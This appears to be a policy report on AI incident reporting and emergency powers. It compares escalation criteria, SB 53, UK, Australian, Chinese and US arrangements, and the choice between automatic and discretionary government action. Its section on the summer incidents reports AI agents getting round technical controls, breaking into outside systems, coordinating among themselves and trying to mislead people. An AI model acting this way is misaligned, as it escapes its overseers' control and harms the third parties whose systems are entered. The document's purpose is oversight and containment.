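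The emergency office defended the threshold by saying that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This concern is reasonable, since officials who receive reports of every minor breach may overlook the important ones. But it is hard to see why an office that handles catastrophic AI risk would not want to hear about hundreds of agents breaking into another company. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a review of how California should implement SB 53, also concludes that the state needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

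### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether such rules catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They drew up 27 possible criteria from AI law and from fields such as public health, finance and aviation, and reduced them to eight. An assessor applies these in order:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor? |
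| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this area, as many do for military AI? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with recent ones, so that they should be assessed together? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? |
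| 6. Cross-border spread | Does containing it require several countries? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems share? |

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, and applies if criterion 3 is met or if severe harm spreads across borders. "Alert" means governments should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

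The paper then walks ten documented incidents through the criteria. It escalates five, puts two on alert and discards three:

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Thousands of users make sexualised deepfakes with Grok | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
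| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| An AI agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its code | Alert | Signal of a wider risk |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to choose targets | Discard | Outside the scope |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
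| Russian military intelligence funds AI-made fake news | Escalate | Part of a cross-border pattern with irreversible effects |
| A linked network seeds chatbots' training data with propaganda | Escalate | Same pattern |

Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the results, so the five escalations are weak evidence that the criteria work. They didn't test the criteria on harmless incidents, so the results can't show how many false alarms the criteria would produce. The two Russian cases overlap and share an entry in a public incident database. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and recommend exercises with people from several organisations.

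Two of the escalations also don't follow from the paper's own rule. The deepfakes and the psychological harm scored level 3 in several categories, but neither reached level 4 in any category on the measured scale, so the rule, applied strictly, would not have escalated them. The authors treat this as a fault in the scale, which has no way of adding up different kinds of harm. They may be right, but the assessors escalated these two cases on their own judgement.

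The order of the criteria also matters. An assessor who can't confirm that AI was involved in a ricin plot discards it at criterion 1, before reaching the criterion about weapons. Police investigating a real plot might not know for weeks whether the suspects had used a chatbot, so a safer rule would keep the case open until they knew. A national plan would also have to change criterion 6, because otherwise a disaster confined to one country might not be escalated to that country's own ministers.

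The paper is stronger in its criticisms of existing laws, because readers can check them against the legal texts. It assessed the laws as they stood in April 2026. A few months later, California's threshold did not cover the OpenAI incident, much as the paper had described, and this is better evidence than the paper's own test.

### Waiting for confirmed harm

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft within hours but will probably never see what the thief does with the model. California's reporting rule requires the developer to report the theft only after it has led to death or injury, which the developer may have no way of knowing. The EU's definition also requires harm in nearly every case.

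Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" to describe how developers can see the dangerous event, while hospitals, police and victims see the harm. Developers also have the least reason to report. Gomez and colleagues would drop the requirement for confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the event and its results.

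Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. Criterion 3 is adapted from this rule and covers AI incidents involving assistance with weapons, stolen model weights or loss of control.

A short list of this kind leaves little room for delay, but AI incidents have no equivalent of the laboratory test that confirms smallpox. Stolen weights are a fairly clear event, but "assistance" with a weapon is as vague as the "meaningful uplift" in company policies. Assistance could mean anything from a chemistry fact in a textbook to a working design.

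### Judging each incident alone

At the peak of the Grok incident, users were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, a rate that would produce a million images in just over six days. Gomez and colleagues suggest that one such image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, which is below the threshold for escalation. A regulator who assessed each image separately could therefore dismiss them all.

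SB 53 measures catastrophic risk by a "single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has such a rule, which requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. Criterion 4 combines AI incidents that occur within a set period and share a technical fault, a model capability or a context of use.

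Finding a pattern across companies requires seeing reports from several of them, which is a good reason to send all reports to one office. Even that office would miss some patterns. For example, intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and no AI company's data would have revealed the whole operation.

The definition of a shared cause also determines the number of alarms. If "the model made a mistake" counts as a cause, every incident belongs to the same group, but if incidents must involve the same bug in the same version of a model, officials will rarely group them.

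### Definitions that nobody can test

The EU counts breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights as incidents. Before a developer could use this as a trigger, somebody would have to list the obligations, decide what breaches each one and work out how a breach would appear in the developer's records. "Serious harm to a person's health" is also hard to use as a trigger, because the developer rarely sees a medical report.

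California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are much clearer, but they don't cover a wide range of smaller incidents. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which could fall well below both figures.

DORA sets several moderate thresholds for incidents, including affecting more than 10% of a firm's users or 100,000 clients, lasting more than 24 hours, reaching at least two EU countries or costing more than €100,000. A firm can check most of these from its own records on the day. An AI version might count the outside systems that an agent entered, or the hours before anybody stopped it. These numbers measure harm only roughly, but the developer would have them long before a court decided whether anyone's rights had been infringed.

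### Harms with no start or end

A standing condition is a continuing harm with no clear beginning, end or single incident. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues put this at around 500,000 people. Anthropic found that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had the potential for severe "disempowerment", in which a chatbot undermines a person's judgement. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

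No incident rule works well for widespread risk. If 500,000 people at risk count as an incident, the trigger is always on and officials will learn to ignore it. If they don't count, nobody has to act, however many people are affected.

Banks accept that some fraud will occur, measure their usual losses and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. To do the same for AI, companies and regulators would first have to agree on categories, since OpenAI's risk factors and Anthropic's disempowerment differ. Companies would then have to measure continuously how often each category occurs, instead of publishing occasional studies. A regulator could set the tolerance only after that, for example at a sudden jump above the baseline or a rise that lasts several months.

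The sample has to be large to detect a small change in the rate. In a random sample of a million users, a rate of 0.07% gives about 700 people. A rise to 0.08% would add about 100, which is almost four times the usual random variation and clearly worth investigating. In a sample of 10,000, the same rise would take the expected number from 7 to 8, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Few organisations other than the developers have data on a million users.

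An alarm based only on the rate can also miss a growing problem. If the number of users grows by half and the rate stays the same, another 250,000 people show these signs but no alarm goes off. The government should therefore track the total too. Setting a tolerance also means treating the existing level of harm as normal, which seems hard to justify when nobody chose that level. Pairing the alarm with a target for reducing the baseline would help.

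### The summer incidents under the criteria

Narayan told Parliament in September that AI agents in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had got round technical controls, entered real systems they were not supposed to reach and set up channels to coordinate with each other. Some had tried to get people to do things the operators never intended. He also gave reasons to interpret the incidents cautiously. All of them happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some of the tasks were impossible as set, and some models had been told they were in a simulation. He said existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

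Under the eight criteria, the OpenAI incident passes the questions on causation and scope and then leads to immediate escalation, regardless of the amount of harm, because OpenAI had lost control of the agents. AISI's incident is harder to classify because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access and no agent broke out of its test environment. Criterion 3 applies if "loss of control" means acting against real people without permission, but not if it means escaping. Either way, the incident should reach at least "alert" as a near miss, because other testers used similar arrangements.

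Considering the incidents together strengthens the case for escalation. In both OpenAI's and AISI's incidents, capable agents with a difficult task and too little supervision treated real systems as part of the exercise. Separately, OpenAI's looked like the result of an unknown flaw in one piece of software, and AISI's looked like the result of an internet connection that should have been off. Meta has also disclosed that its models entered other organisations' systems, as Anthropic's models had. An official who saw all the reports would have had good reason to warn every developer and testing body.

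Narayan's caveats are a reasonable argument against panic but a less convincing one against a trigger, because the companies' controls failed even though better ones were available. If known security measures would have prevented the incidents, the government could usefully require them.

### A proposal for notification within 24 hours

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a definition of incidents that doesn't require harm to have occurred. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident.

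The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency effort to contain it, investigate the cause with extensive access to the model, and require all relevant developers to improve their security. Ortega takes these powers from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

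This definition avoids the main weakness of California's. If OpenAI had claimed that its agents couldn't leave the test environment, the agents' first connection to the internet would have been an incident, whatever they did next. But a company that writes its own case can make the claims so vague that few events weaken them, so the agency would need the power to reject a case. Precise claims could also lead to a report whenever a user got round a minor safeguard.

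Ortega's proposal applies only to models in public use, so it would have missed the summer incidents. The paper mentions that developers could, in principle, also write such cases for internal use, and after those incidents it is difficult to see why internal use should be exempt.

Even reporting within 24 hours is slow compared with how fast AI agents act. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours during one attack. A report the next day would have been too late to stop the attack, though early enough to warn other companies. Whoever can shut down the agents has to be able to do so without waiting for the government.

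### Near misses and the UK's plans

OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mission Local. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. A duty to report near misses might have alerted someone outside the company to those signals.

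Near misses are useful triggers because they are more common than disasters. If one escape in 50 causes serious harm, there is a 90% chance that the first five will cause none. A government that acts after the fifth escape will therefore usually act before serious harm occurs.

California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI disclosed its incident, and other companies might conclude that it is safer to say nothing. Aviation deals with this problem by investigating near misses to prevent accidents, without assigning blame. A similar rule for AI could prevent prompt, honest reports from being used to punish the companies that make them, while penalising any attempt to hide an incident. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that required near-miss reports.

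The UK Cabinet Office is considering adding such a requirement through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it. The risks it wants to cover include AI systems that evade human oversight. Ministers still have to settle the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would carry out the rules. They have funded a separate programme to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

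Much will depend on who has to report. The government described the changes as protection for essential services such as hospitals and utilities. If only those operators had to report, the rules would miss incidents like the summer's, which began inside AI developers and a testing institute. An invented rule that would have covered them might read:

> A developer or tester notifies the AI Security Institute within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent has entered a system, or tried to deceive a person, without its operator's authorisation. This applies in testing and in public use, whether or not the agent causes harm. If three reports within 90 days share a cause, the institute informs the minister within two days.

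OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed enough incidents in July to reach the threshold of three, assuming the institute judged that they had the same cause. Which authority then takes charge is a separate decision. The rule has a flaw, because in July the institute would have been reporting to itself. It would have to report its own incidents to another body, such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

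## Assigning actions to named authorities

The hypothetical notification rule requires nothing further once the AI Security Institute has informed the minister. For anything more to happen, the plan has to assign an action, which involves more than naming a minister.

### What an assignment contains

Suppose the institute has received three reports within 90 days of AI agents breaking into outside systems during tests, all for the same reason. The assigned action is an order to developers to stop such tests until they have fixed the problem. The assignment needs six elements, shown here with invented entries:

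| Element | Entry in the plan | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead body | The AI minister, or whoever takes over the minister's AI duties | Each department waits for another |
| Deputy | The security minister, if the AI minister hasn't replied within 12 hours | The order waits for one person to get off a plane |
| Legal power | An Act that lets the minister suspend tests that endanger outsiders | The company can treat the order as a request |
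| Budget | £10 million that the minister can spend without asking the Treasury | Officials spend the first week looking for money |
| Deadline | 48 hours after the institute's notice | The minister keeps asking for more evidence |
| Rule for disputes | The prime minister settles disagreements between ministers within 24 hours. A company may appeal but has to obey in the meantime | An argument about responsibility uses up the lead time |

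A prime minister can choose a lead and a deputy in an afternoon, but Parliament usually needs months to pass an Act, so the legal power to act has to exist before the trigger is met. Drafters can easily forget to budget for the engineers who check that a company has obeyed an order, because the order itself seems to cost the government nothing.

### From three reports to an order

With all six elements in place, a developer might receive this within two days of the institute's notice:

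> Under section [ ] of the [ ] Act, you must by 6 p.m. today disconnect from the internet every AI agent running a hacking test. You must send all logs to the AI Security Institute within 24 hours. You may restart a test once the institute confirms in writing that the agent cannot reach outside systems. You may appeal to the High Court, but the order applies in the meantime. It expires after 28 days unless the minister renews it.

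A British drafter would struggle to fill in the brackets today. Authority could also be missing at several other points on the way to the order:

1. Developers have to report the incidents. In September 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from its chair to the AI minister, asked what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. It also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Ministers were still only considering a reporting duty in October.
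2. The institute has to decide that the reports share a cause. It needs the companies' logs to do so, and a company that provides logs voluntarily can also withhold them.
3. A minister has to take charge. If no department has AI emergencies among its duties, officials will first have to agree on one.
4. The minister needs the legal power to give the order. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. The Civil Contingencies Act allows emergency regulations, but only in the most serious emergencies, and a hacking test that hurt nobody would probably not qualify.
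5. The order has to bind the company. A British minister can regulate what an American developer does or sells in the UK. To stop a test in an American data centre, the minister would have to ask Washington.
6. Somebody has to check that the company has obeyed and penalise it if it hasn't. That takes a right to inspect and a power to fine, which the Act would also have to create.

### Lead departments and COBR in the UK

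The UK's general rule is that the department dealing with a subject day to day also identifies the serious risks in it, plans for them and leads the response. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on the plan's first year, calls this the lead government department model. The energy department, for example, leads on power cuts.

When an emergency involves several departments, ministers and officials agree a joint response through COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. In 2025 the government merged the team that runs COBR with its long-term planners to form the COBR Directorate. Over the following year, COBR supported the responses to a meningitis outbreak in Kent and a hantavirus outbreak on a ship. This flexibility across different kinds of emergency would also help in an AI emergency, but a COBR meeting doesn't give any minister new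 legal powers. The Institute for Government points out that the Amber Book, the government's crisis manual, also depends on a shared understanding of what the response is for.

Since the Covid-19 inquiry, the Cabinet Office has also co-led on "whole-system" risks, which affect most of society at once. The UK government kept the lead departments for these risks because they have the expertise and know the organisations in their sectors. It also worried that duplicating work would leave people unsure whom to contact.

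It has been hard to find out which department leads on AI. In February 2026 an MP asked how the government coordinated its preparations for losing control of an AI system. The written answer in March, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for studies of alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), but named no coordinating body.

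Assigning actions to named authorities became harder on 22 July, when the new government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* says that AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and the Government Digital Service to the culture department. Any target assigned to DSIT's permanent secretary, such as the invented one for AI agents, now needs a new owner. So do the cross-government technology risks that the Government Cyber Action Plan assigned to the same official in January.

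A department can cease to exist soon after it is given a responsibility. In December 2025, Starmer (2025), then prime minister, moved responsibility for severe space weather from the energy department to DSIT, which no longer existed seven months later. His statement is still a good model for an AI assignment because it is short and public, and it puts one department in charge of both policy and response.

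The Institute for Government warns that such changes take time and energy, and says DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up. Two weeks after DSIT was abolished, MPs complained that they still did not know where its civil servants would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*. A plan can reduce the damage by attaching each duty to a function, such as AI safety, and requiring that a successor be named on the day of any reorganisation.

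The move could still help, because the people who test AI models now work for the same department as the people who run COBR. The new reporting lines are less clear. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announces an AI Taskforce that Lord Vallance chairs and Narayan leads. Vallance reports to the prime minister, while the Taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the most senior civil servant. The Taskforce is based with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. An official with an urgent draft order could reasonably take it to any of these four people, only two of whom are ministers. The Taskforce's stated remit is growth and public services, so it may never have to handle a crisis, in which case someone else needs that job.

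### AI as a chronic risk

In the UK, a lead government department plans for each risk in the National Security Risk Assessment. Whether AI is listed as a separate risk therefore affects who has to prepare for it.

The Cabinet Office (2023) narrowed the National Risk Register, the public version of this assessment, to acute risks, which it describes as "discrete events that may require an emergency response". Chronic risks are long-term problems that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. Officials assess them by a different method in the UK government's separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

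In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include AI systems escaping human control. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that DSIT's own AI risk register covered loss of control. The UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July, eight days before it abolished DSIT.

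The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk. The register has 95 entries, including new ones for digital failures and attacks on data infrastructure, but the guide describes no new entry for an AI system escaping control. For an acute risk, the lead department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible, and officials plan for it. AI mostly enters these scenarios as a factor in other risks, because each risk's owner has to show how chronic risks make that risk worse.

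An AI-assisted cyberattack therefore already falls under cyberattacks, but a group of AI agents that copy themselves between foreign data centres fits no obvious category. The full assessment is secret and may contain AI scenarios that the public register leaves out, but hospitals and power companies can't prepare for scenarios they have never seen.

Classing AI as a chronic risk suits harms such as lost jobs and declining trust. The government could keep that classification and list loss of control separately as an acute risk, with its own lead department. It already does this for disease, listing antimicrobial resistance as a chronic risk and an outbreak of a new infection as an acute one.

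The two-year limit that Mengesha and colleagues describe for the assessment applies only to malicious risks. The Cabinet Office says departments estimate the likelihood of each risk "within the next two to five years". According to the guide, assessors use two years for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, and five years for accidents and natural hazards. An AI agent that breaks into a company without being told to doesn't fit either category well. Five years seems the safer choice, although an indicator that doubles every five months would double twelve times in that period, which makes any estimate of likelihood close to a guess.

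Ministers have several chances to fill these gaps. The Cabinet Office planned to publish new expectations for lead departments in autumn 2026, and its review of the Civil Contingencies Act should report in March 2027. The Cabinet Office is also reviving the "War Books", central protocols for how each department would respond to an attack on the UK. A War Books chapter on AI could assign the kind of actions that a living plan needs.

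### Australia's proposed AI crisis plan

Australia manages crises by hazard, and each hazard has a designated leader and a national plan. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue that AI doesn't fit any of these hazards. The closest is a cyber incident, for which the cybersecurity minister leads the response and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates it. But the definition requires harm to the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data, and a chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon might cause no such harm.

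Grundy and Sadler want the government to add AI incidents to the list and write a plan for them. The plan would set out in advance who can authorise each response, such as restricting access to a model, returning a service to an earlier version or asking a data centre to cut off computing power. They also want a review of Australia's critical infrastructure law so that it clearly covers companies that provide large-scale computing for AI. AI companies and data centre operators would meet the government's crisis coordinators before an incident, because few of these businesses know how Australia's emergency system works.

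In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government says it will deal with AI incidents through the existing framework. It says it is preparing for "any potential AI-related incident" and evaluating how AI harms fit that framework, but the plan doesn't yet name who would lead the response to an AI emergency.

A separate category for AI incidents would solve one problem, but some events would then have two leaders and two plans. If criminals used an AI model to attack a bank, the event would be both a cyber incident and an AI incident. Australia would need a rule for who leads in such cases. For example, the cybersecurity minister might lead unless the response requires action against the model itself.

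### China's emergency system

China has had a single framework for emergencies since the early 2000s, known as "One Plan, Three Systems". The plan is the emergency plan, and the three systems are the institutions that carry it out, their working procedures and the laws behind them. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that the Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

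- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention". That September, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and follow the same four phases. In China's general emergency system, the severity of an emergency helps determine which level of government takes charge.

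Grundy and Sadler describe China as the only country with a national plan for responding to an AI crisis. That description is generous, because the national plan puts AI on a list and the TC260 guidelines mostly cover what companies should do. Zhang and colleagues write that measures to prevent a catastrophe during research and development "remain underdeveloped".

The Chinese government can stop the release of some AI models without first declaring an emergency, which the British government cannot do. Under rules from 2023, before a company releases a public-facing model that could influence public opinion, it has to register the model and pass a security assessment. But the assessments mainly concern content, including whether a model upholds "core socialist values", so a model could pass even if it were dangerously good at biology.

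Zhang and colleagues propose using this system for catastrophic risks. Regulators would require tests for dangerous capabilities, and every leading developer would have to maintain an if-then policy with thresholds and planned safeguards. Writing the policy would be part of prevention, and testing models against it at set intervals would be part of monitoring. Zhang and colleagues compare this with fire-resistant building codes, which they consider more important than fire escapes.

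The proposal builds on a voluntary framework that two Chinese organisations, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, published in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A developer that approaches a yellow line adds safeguards and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may have to restrict further development or release. These lines correspond closely to a trigger and a critical level, but the framework leaves the action to the developer rather than to a public authority.

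### Powers and proposals in the United States

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all its customers to make sure it complied, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

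The order clearly came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and had an immediate effect, but its legal basis was weak. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as an unprecedented use of export control law to control the mere use of a model, when that law normally covers transfers of sensitive technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog examines whether the law could treat individual answers from a model as controlled technology. That theory would avoid the problem of showing that Anthropic had released technology, because users plainly receive the answers. But the order targeted the two models and didn't mention their answers.

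Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. Other developers therefore couldn't tell from its text what would lead to a similar order against them.

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed a new AI emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate government departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency. It would resemble the White House office for pandemics, which makes sure that plans exist and keeps the president informed. The government would also decide in advance which agency does what, and run a hotline with experts who can recognise an AI emergency. In the paper's scenario of an AI escaping control, some of the developer's employees are worried but don't know whom to tell. The unit would help them report their concerns, but another authority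 would still have to give any orders.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint from 2 June, would expand the role of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the model. The developer would decide, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for its evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty.

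This would improve on purely voluntary testing, and OpenAI also wants Congress to give CAISI permanent legal status and adequate funding. But even the most dangerous test result would lead only to a recommendation. The blueprint argues that no single company should decide the pace of AI, yet it lets each company decide whether to release its own model.

Three proposals in Congress, none yet law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

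| Proposal | Could the government stop a release? | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues' emergency unit | Not by itself | Alerts national security advisers |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No | Compulsory tests, with release allowed if CAISI is late |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if the model is dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, because advanced models need approval first | |
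| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act provides a power to block models but no binding standards, which leaves a lot to the regulator's judgement. Developers would find it harder to predict a decision, and a court would have less to test it against. Under the MONITOR Act, the company bears any delay, since it can't release a model until the regulator approves it. The SAFE AI Act has the widest powers, but most of them would take 18 months to start, during which an indicator that doubles every five months would grow about twelvefold.

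### Automatic action or official discretion

An assigned action can be automatic, meaning it applies as soon as a condition specified in law is met, or discretionary, meaning a minister has the power to act and decides whether to use it. Most of the arrangements above are discretionary.

Automatic action saves the time ministers would take to decide. In the hospital example, two extra months of deciding would lower the highest safe trigger from 10 hours to about 7.6. But a minister with discretion can respond to a danger that no legislator foresaw, as Lutnick tried to do in June.

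Drafting the measure in advance saves much of the same time without giving up discretion. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that countries are too divided to agree on AI rules now and should prepare to coordinate after a crisis. It recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" measures, and gives the example of a Montreal Protocol amendment on refrigerant gases that American officials fully drafted years before it was politically possible. In Britain, Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic.

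Automatic action is also more credible than a minister's promise to act. The minister may hesitate once an order threatens jobs or an election, and a developer that expects lobbying to work has little reason to prepare for the order. But a legislature can still change its mind. In 2011 the US Congress set up automatic spending cuts that would start if its members failed to agree on a budget deal. They failed, the cuts began in 2013, and Congress then voted several times to soften them. Those votes were public, though, whereas a minister can often weaken a discretionary policy by doing nothing.

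Letting an official decide whether to act is useful when a test result is wrong. Suppose a quarterly test has a 5% chance of setting off the trigger falsely. Over four years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56%. Requiring an immediate second test would reduce this to about 4% if the two errors were independent. They would not be independent if the test itself had a fault, like the setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on the Zero Energy network. An official can notice such an error and wait for a corrected result. But officials also sometimes wait when the original result was right, and those mistakes are harder to see.

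Automatic rules work well when everyone can see the trigger and a false alarm does little harm. American stock exchanges, for example, stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. China tried tighter limits in January 2016 but suspended them within a week, after investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. An AI developer that expected an automatic ban might similarly rush to release a model.

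There are democratic arguments for both ministerial discretion and automatic laws. A minister who uses discretion has to answer to Parliament for the decision. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, for example, lapse within a week of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. But ministers can also use discretion in secret, as with the unpublished order to Anthropic. With an automatic law, elected representatives debate the condition that triggers it in public beforehand, when no particular company is under threat.

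An automatic law still requires human judgement, because somebody has to certify that the condition has been met. If a law had applied once AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, the decision would have fallen to whoever interpreted METR's estimate, because its range extended both above and below that threshold. That person would probably be an unelected technical official. Ministers might also put pressure on the testers if they disliked the likely result.

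The best choice therefore depends on the action. Automatic rules suit reversible steps that cause little disruption, such as extra testing, warnings to hospitals or a short pause in a risky experiment. For a more disruptive step, such as taking a widely used model out of service, a minister should decide by a deadline. For steps in between, a plan could use an order that takes effect after 48 hours unless the minister stops it and publishes the reason, so that a person can still decide but has to justify not acting.

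OpenAI's blueprint also contains an automatic rule, but it favours release, because a company can sell its model if CAISI's evaluation is late. An understaffed agency would then lose its influence when it was busiest, and several companies could overwhelm it by submitting models at once. Congress could reverse the rule so that a late evaluation limits the model to vetted customers. But the agency could then keep the limit in place indefinitely by never finishing, so the limit would have to expire, perhaps after 30 days.

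## Building and testing the capabilities the actions need

A minister with legal powers, a budget and a 48-hour deadline can still fail if no official knows how to find the computers an AI agent is running on. Narayan (2026) gave a historical example in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

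Most assigned actions need several response capabilities at once. To enforce the hypothetical order to disconnect AI agents, the government needs people who can read a developer's logs at night, engineers who can tell whether an agent is offline, and someone at the company who will answer the phone. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding from its research on advanced AI: governments have to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it happens.

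### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

A government can also build the wrong capabilities. The UK, for example, prepared for an influenza pandemic. In its 2011 strategy, the government assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so it planned to treat the sick, vaccinate people once a vaccine existed and cope with many deaths. It therefore had little reason to build mass testing or large-scale contact tracing. In 2020 it had to improvise both, because people without symptoms could spread the new virus and only a test could detect it in them.

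Rehearsing the plan did not expose this gap. In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe flu pandemic. They found that the country's plans could not cope with one, but the flu scenario gave them little reason to ask about contact tracing. Earlier that year, the much smaller Exercise Alice had come closer to what the country would need. It simulated an outbreak of MERS, a less expected disease caused by a coronavirus. Its participants asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation for different groups of contacts, including people without symptoms.

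The Cabinet Office acknowledges that its worst-case pandemic scenario was based on influenza and says planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread. It is also reviewing the method behind the National Security Risk Assessment, partly so that officials consider several scenarios for a risk, and plans to start applying the results in 2027.

### Working backwards from many scenarios

Capability-based planning tries to avoid this mistake. Planners collect many different scenarios, list what the government would have to be able to do in each, and compare the list with what it can do now. They don't need to know which scenario is most likely. Defence and homeland security planners have used the method for decades. In this invented example, a cloud company is one that rents out computers over the internet:

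| Response capability | AI agent escapes | Criminals attack hospitals with a downloaded model | AI-assisted biological attack | Can the government do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring ministers, companies and experts together within two hours | Needed | Needed | Needed | Partly |
| Find out which AI model was involved | Needed | Needed | Needed | No |
| Get a cloud company to shut down a customer's machines | Needed | Needed | | No |
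| Run hospitals without their computers | | Needed | | Partly |
| Develop a vaccine for a new disease within 100 days | | | Needed | No |

If the planners had considered only the biological attack, they would have left out cloud companies and hospital computers. With all three scenarios, they can see that the government should probably start by learning to identify the model, because it can't do this yet and would need to in each one.

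The choice of scenarios still affects which capabilities are listed. The US government derived its national list of capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this skewed the list towards terrorist threats and away from others.

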